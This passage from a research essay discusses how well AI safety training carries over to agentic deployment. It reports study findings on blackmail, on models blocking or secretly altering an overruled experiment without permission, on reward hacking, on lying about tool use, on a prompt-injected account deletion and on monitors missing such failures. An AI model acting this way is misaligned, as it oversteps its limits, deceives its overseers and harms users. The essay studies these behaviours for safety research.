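If the model behaved safely in 78% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, this is only 0.25 nats per transcript. The average transcript had about 3,000 tokens, so almost everything in it was already typical of the model. Responses written with an extra instruction would differ more from the model's usual ones, so the model could learn more from them.

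In the cleanest test of changing the inputs, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning in chat environments where users made harmful requests. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but kept the users' messages the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. An early version of Sonnet 4 improved slightly faster on the agentic tests when training included the modified environments, and the difference was statistically significant. This supports matching, since even superficial features of agentic inputs helped. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the new system prompts, some of which tried to justify the harmful request.

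### Which rule does the model learn?

Domain adaptation bounds compare training and deployment inputs and count the model's errors, but they don't account for which rule the model learns when several fit its training data. A model trained on near-copies of the deployment scenario could learn a narrow rule, such as not sabotaging a rival AI after reading about it in company emails, or a general one, such as not using illegitimate means to reach a goal. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the bound sets the same limit on their error in deployment.

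A simple model shows why reasons might help. Suppose a learner starts with some probability for a general rule $G$ and a narrow rule $N$. After $n$ training examples, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(G\mid \text{data})}{P(N\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i, G)}{P(y_i\mid x_i, N)}.$$

If each response contains only the safe action, both rules make it equally probable, so adding examples doesn't change the odds between them. If each response also explains the decision, and the explanation is 1.1 times as probable under the general rule, 50 examples multiply the odds in favor of that rule by about 117. This would raise the general rule's probability from 20% to 97%, for example.

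Gradient descent doesn't literally compare rules this way, but the model may explain how dissimilar data can be informative. A general rule about legitimate means can produce good advice about a power grid, which a narrow rule about an AI reading company emails can't. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suggest that the advice data worked by teaching ethical reasoning.

The most dissimilar data were documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, rather than conversations. Training a base model on both reduced its blackmail rate after later fine-tuning to 19%, compared with 65% for a model given only the same fine-tuning. Improvements from the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning.

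However, unmatched data help only if what the model learns from them generalises to deployment, and developers can't yet predict this well. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation reached 0.45 for similarity between the model's internal states when applying the values. The study concerns values, not input formats, but it suggests that similarity between texts can be a poor predictor of how a model will generalise.

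Matched data can also work when general data don't. In the earlier experiment on privacy advice, Bakman and colleagues needed examples from the affected subject to repair the model. Those examples supplied a distinction that the model apparently didn't learn from the general safety data.

Newer Claude models still behave badly in some agentic tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory that had overruled an agent's objections to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both Claude models told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers were searching for failures and adapted the scenario to particular models, so the rates don't rank the models fairly. But they do show that very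 low rates on the original blackmail test don't rule out other unauthorised actions.

### Reward hacking and chat-style safety training

Another Anthropic study, from 2025, gives more direct evidence that chat training can miss agentic behaviour. In it, models learned to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. They also began to misbehave in other ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

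This comparison is cleaner than the one between successive Claude models because the same safety training had different effects in two settings. But the models had first learned to misbehave through task training, so their habit of misbehaving on agentic tasks may have been both stronger and less well covered by the safety data.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked it to fill in a code template. It could fit both kinds of training data by behaving differently in each format.

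Unmatched chat data worked better when used after training on insecure code. A version of GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the code template, though this was still about ten times its rate without the template. Chat training can remove most of the misalignment that appears in another format, at least in this small experiment.

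The reward-hacking study also shows that the effect of training on an action depends on how the model interprets it. When the researchers told models during training that hacking was acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The instruction apparently made hacking less of a sign that the model should behave badly elsewhere. But in a related experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers under an instruction that made this acceptable, and 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the same instruction appeared in later tests.

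### Fine-tuning on agentic tasks

Developers often fine-tune models on successful examples of ordinary agentic work. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make agents more dangerous even when every example is harmless. The table gives the paper's results for web navigation before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
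|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Hahm and colleagues treat the rise in completed harmful tasks as a loss of alignment. That seems right for Llama, which refused much less often after fine-tuning. But GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often, so they may have completed more harmful tasks mainly because they had become better at using websites. An agent that tries a harmful task and fails isn't aligned, but its failure lowers the attack success rate. In code generation, all five models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, refused less often after fine-tuning.

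Hahm and colleagues' remedy needed no further fine-tuning. They searched automatically for a phrase to place at the start of each response, choosing the one that best led the agent to refuse the harmful tasks and complete the ordinary ones in a small set. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points in web navigation and 45 in code generation, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. This suggests that the models could still recognise many harmful tasks. If so, a small set of matched safety examples might also work. Hahm and colleagues compared their method with other prompts and with separate safety classifiers, but not with safety mixing.

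Plaut tested matched training directly, using 144 simulated tasks in which an agent could cause harm while carrying out mostly legitimate requests. All 19 open models initially tested scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted immediately instead of gathering information. Plaut then trained four models to prefer safe attempts over unsafe ones on half the tasks, and tested them on the other half. Safety improved greatly, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness alone.

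The training and test tasks matched unusually closely because they came from the same benchmark. The second stage started from the safer model, and the training method, DPO, discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. This may help explain why so much of the gain lasted.

Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, even when they were trained for both goals at once. The training data matched the deployment scenario and included attempts that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, but this wasn't enough for the models to learn the strategy behind those attempts, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options.

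### Can training make an agent's actions safe?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training is the wrong place to secure safe action. Whether a piece of text is harmful depends largely on the text itself, so a model can learn to recognise it. Whether deleting an account is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action stays within bounds only if

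$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A.$$

Li and Zhao say $A$ doesn't appear in the model's input, so training can't teach the model to respect it. They want software outside the model to check each action against the permissions the user has granted.

Their evidence includes a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. When such an instruction described deleting an account as a routine software test, the original model refused, but the trained model carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks of this kind. It had apparently learned to look for suspicious wording, which these attacks avoided. Safety training can therefore make an agent less safe if the agent learns the wrong rule from it.

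The argument that training can't work applies only when the missing permission is hidden, as in the earlier example of a model that can't tell whether a nurse or a child is asking about a sedative. An operator can often write the permissions into the prompt, and training can then teach the model to follow them. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained agent and an untrained one received the same instructions to use only the permissions that a task required. The trained agent completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often. With unfamiliar interfaces, it still needed a prompt to apply what it had learned.

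Some actions are also wrong whatever permissions the agent has. An agent with permission to send email can use it for blackmail, and a permissions check would let the message through. The agent has to recognise that blackmail is wrong, and Anthropic's results suggest that training can make it much more likely to do so. For deleting accounts or moving money, an external check is more dependable, because an agent that misbehaves in only 1% of risky situations will still misbehave often if it faces enough of them.

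## What if deployment inputs are unknown, changing or chosen by an attacker?

Matching safety data to deployment inputs works only as well as the developer can predict those inputs. Logs of real conversations improve these predictions, but users' habits change, and attackers look for inputs the developer didn't expect. A developer can instead train for the worst case over a range of possible deployments. This protects the model only within that range, and it can make the model perform worse in the deployments that actually occur.

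### Where can a developer get deployment inputs?

After launch, the most direct source of information about deployment inputs is the service's own logs. If the tutoring company finds 200 risky requests in a month's traffic, it can copy their formats when it writes new safety data. If privacy rules stop staff from reading conversations, a program could classify each one and keep only the totals, such as how many risky requests were quiz items. The company could use those totals to set importance weights by format, but it would have no real requests to imitate when writing new examples.

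Before launch, a developer may have logs from an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to simulate the release of new OpenAI models. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next response, and measured the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured the same rates in real traffic.

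Thirteen rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was only slightly more accurate than assuming no change, doing better in 11 of 20 categories. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

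Old conversations were a fairly good substitute for new ones. Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error and found that changes in users' inputs alone made forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. This evidence covers only successive models in the same product. If a company adds an agent that can read email, its old chat logs won't contain any malicious emails. Logs also miss rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

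Simulating an agent is harder because its inputs include the results of its own actions. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original records, the code files, past tool results and read-only network services, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, it did so 11.6% of the time. They used the simulator for testing, but a developer could also use one to turn logged tasks into agentic safety examples.

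Outside researchers rarely have private logs, but they can use public substitutes such as WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### How much do real prompts change?

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this question by dividing 479,000 English WildChat prompts, with ChatGPT's responses, in three ways: by time, into 12 consecutive periods; by user, into groups based on when they joined and how often they wrote; and by location, into nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

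They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, making 81 models, and tested them in 192 combinations of training and deployment settings. In each test, GPT-4o judged whether the model's response was better than that of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the deployment setting. The table also gives the MAUVE score for similarity between the training and deployment prompts. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

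| What changed | Prompt similarity | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in performance.

In the time tests, prompts became less similar and models lost more often as the gap between training and deployment grew. But similarity doesn't explain the difference between the rows, because prompts were more similar across user groups than across time periods, yet models lost twice as often across user groups. One likely reason is that the oracle's training data in the time tests also included the earlier months. Heavy users also reuse templates, so some oracles may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Comparing two models trained on different random samples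 would show how often a model loses without any shift.

The results provide little direct evidence about safety, because Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations. Risky requests could change faster or more slowly than ordinary ones. But later prompts in their data tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions, so safety data written in the style of early prompts would gradually match deployment inputs less closely.

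### Why doesn't a low average stop an attacker?

Suppose a model fails on 1% of risky chat inputs and 20% of risky agentic inputs. If a share $q$ of risky inputs are agentic, its average failure rate is

$$(1-q)\times 1\% + q\times 20\%.$$

The overall failure rate is 1.95% when 5% of the inputs are agentic and 10.5% when half are. A developer who measured 1.95% at launch could therefore see failures rise fivefold without any change to the model, just because more people started using agents. An attacker who always chooses agentic inputs succeeds 20% of the time whatever other users do. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89%.

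A bound on average error does not guarantee protection against this attacker. If the average failure rate is at most $B$ and one kind of input makes up a share $q$ of the total, the failure rate on that kind can be as high as $B/q$. For example, a bound of 2% allows failures on 40% of agentic inputs if they make up 5% of the total. An attacker who finds one input that always causes a failure can keep sending it.

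A developer could apply the domain adaptation bound by treating the attacker's inputs as the target distribution. However, the developer has no sample of those inputs, and the attacker can change them after seeing how the model responds.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single target with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible targets and minimises the highest average loss in the set:

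$$\min_\theta \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The simplest set contains every mixture of some known groups, such as chat and agentic inputs. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, training repeatedly shifts weight toward the groups with higher loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to prompts grouped by difficulty.

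Suppose the developer can choose between the model above, A, and a more cautious model, B.

| Model | Chat failures | Agentic failures | Average at 5% agentic | Average at 50% agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 10.5% |
| B | 4% | 8% | 4.2% | 6% |

Robust optimisation over all mixtures selects B, because its worst-case failure rate is 8%, compared with 20% for A. But B has the lower average failure rate only if more than 20% of risky inputs are agentic. If the share stays at 5% and no attacker appears, choosing B more than doubles the number of failures. If the optimisation covers only agentic shares between 5% and 10%, it selects A, whose worst case is 2.9%, compared with 4.4% for B.

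When a developer doesn't know the groups, a common choice is a KL ball, the set of all distributions within a KL divergence $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$. The worst average loss in the ball has a convenient form, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, use as their starting point:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] + \lambda\rho\right\}.$$

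The worst distribution multiplies each example's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so examples with high losses count for much more.

A KL ball can be far too pessimistic. Moving from 5% to 50% agentic inputs is a divergence of 0.83 nats. A ball of that radius includes the 50% mix, on which model A fails 10.5% of the time, but it also includes distributions concentrated on the inputs A gets wrong. If A either always or never fails on each input, the worst failure rate in the ball is about 38%.

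The same ball can also be too small. If a distribution includes any input that had zero probability in training, its KL divergence from the training data is infinite, so no KL ball covers a completely new format. A Wasserstein ball can, because it measures distance by how far examples have to move, but the developer then has to define the distance between two prompts. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the set's type and size both determine which shifts the method protects against. If the real deployment distribution lies outside the set, the guarantee doesn't apply.

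### Does robust training work in language models?

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of ball to DPO in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. In one test, they trained a small model on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences changed, while the robust versions stayed fairly stable.

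With Llama 3.1 8B, the KL version raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but lowered a reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. Neither test used harmful requests. The robust versions also have weaker guarantees. Halving the guaranteed limit on parameter error takes about 16 times as much data, versus four times for ordinary DPO, although better proofs might narrow the gap.

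Changes in prompts are closer to the problem of matching safety data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained for the worst case within a fixed total variation distance of the training data. For each small batch, their algorithm finds the example weights that increase the loss most within that limit, then trains on the weighted examples. The resulting reward models were more accurate on average on two unfamiliar datasets, especially for reasoning. By contrast, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the prompts and responses as reliable and guards only against errors in the preference labels. That avoids unnecessary caution, but it wouldn't help with risky requests in a new format.

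Zhu and colleagues tried to make robust optimisation over KL balls less pessimistic. Robust training emphasises examples with high loss, whether they are difficult or mislabelled. Their method, DoRA, uses classifiers to estimate how closely each example's responses resemble those people prefer, then multiplies the example's loss by that estimate. The table shows Mistral 7B's win rate against reference responses when the researchers added plain robust optimisation or DoRA to three methods of training on ranked responses.

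| Task | Method | No robust training | Plain robust training | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | DPO | 75.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Dialogue | RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Dialogue | LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Summaries | DPO | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| Summaries | RRHF | 70.0% | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| Summaries | LIRE | 82.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Plain robust training gained at most one point in three of the six results and lost 8 to 17 points in the others, so caution can substantially reduce performance. DoRA improved five of the six results, but its classifiers need examples from the target, which here are responses people prefer. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of unknown deployment inputs.

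Like other kinds of reweighting, robust training may also lose its effect if the model trains for long enough.

### Broad safety data or a narrow match?

A developer who doesn't know which inputs to expect can also write safety examples in many formats. Suppose 50 examples in one format would cut failures in that format from 20% to 2% and leave nine other formats at 20%, while five examples in each of the ten would cut failures to 8% in all of them. If all risky requests will arrive in a single one of these formats, the narrow set has the lower expected failure rate only if the developer is more than two-thirds sure which one it will be. Against an attacker who can choose any of the ten, the broad set is better, with failures at 8% instead of 20%.

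Broad data would be even more useful if it also helped with formats and failures it didn't include. Adding varied system prompts and unused tools to Claude's chat training did improve its behaviour in agentic tests. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test, but of guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones. Its benchmark, MOOD, has a restricted training set and seven kinds of failure absent from that set, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and lying about tool use.

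For each kind of failure, they trained one guard model on the other six kinds together and compared it with the combined detections of six guard models, each trained on one of those kinds. Training on the six kinds together helped considerably with some failures, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because each separate guard model could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the six combined could wrongly flag up to 6%.

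### Can a monitor catch what training missed?

A monitor can serve as a backup when safety training doesn't cover an input. In MOOD, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but only 39% on average across seven new kinds of failure. It caught 46% of jailbreaks, 3% of hidden tool use and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then added detectors for unfamiliar inputs. One measures perplexity, which is high when a model trained on familiar safe conversations assigns the text low probability. Another measures Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the guard model's internal state is from its usual range. They set every monitor to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, and also tested each one on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

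| Monitor | New failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The detectors helped but still missed more than half of the new failures. Perplexity alone provided most of the improvement, with far fewer false alarms in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's training data removed most of its false alarms, which suggests that developers can correct them with few examples once they notice them. No method caught more than 15% of the hidden tool use, the insecure code or the lies about failed or missing tools. Monitors may therefore be least reliable for agents, whose inputs are also the hardest to anticipate. The jailbreaks weren't designed to evade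 these detectors, so a determined attacker might evade them more often.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that no training set can cover every situation, and that agents should recognise unfamiliar ones and ask for help. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and later finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is acceptable.

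Recognising such situations can be difficult. In a video game that Plaut and his collaborators studied, the coin an agent had to collect was always at the right end during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. Using some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent was unsure of its next move worked better. An agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for help, and the earlier firefighter example showed that doing nothing isn't always safe.
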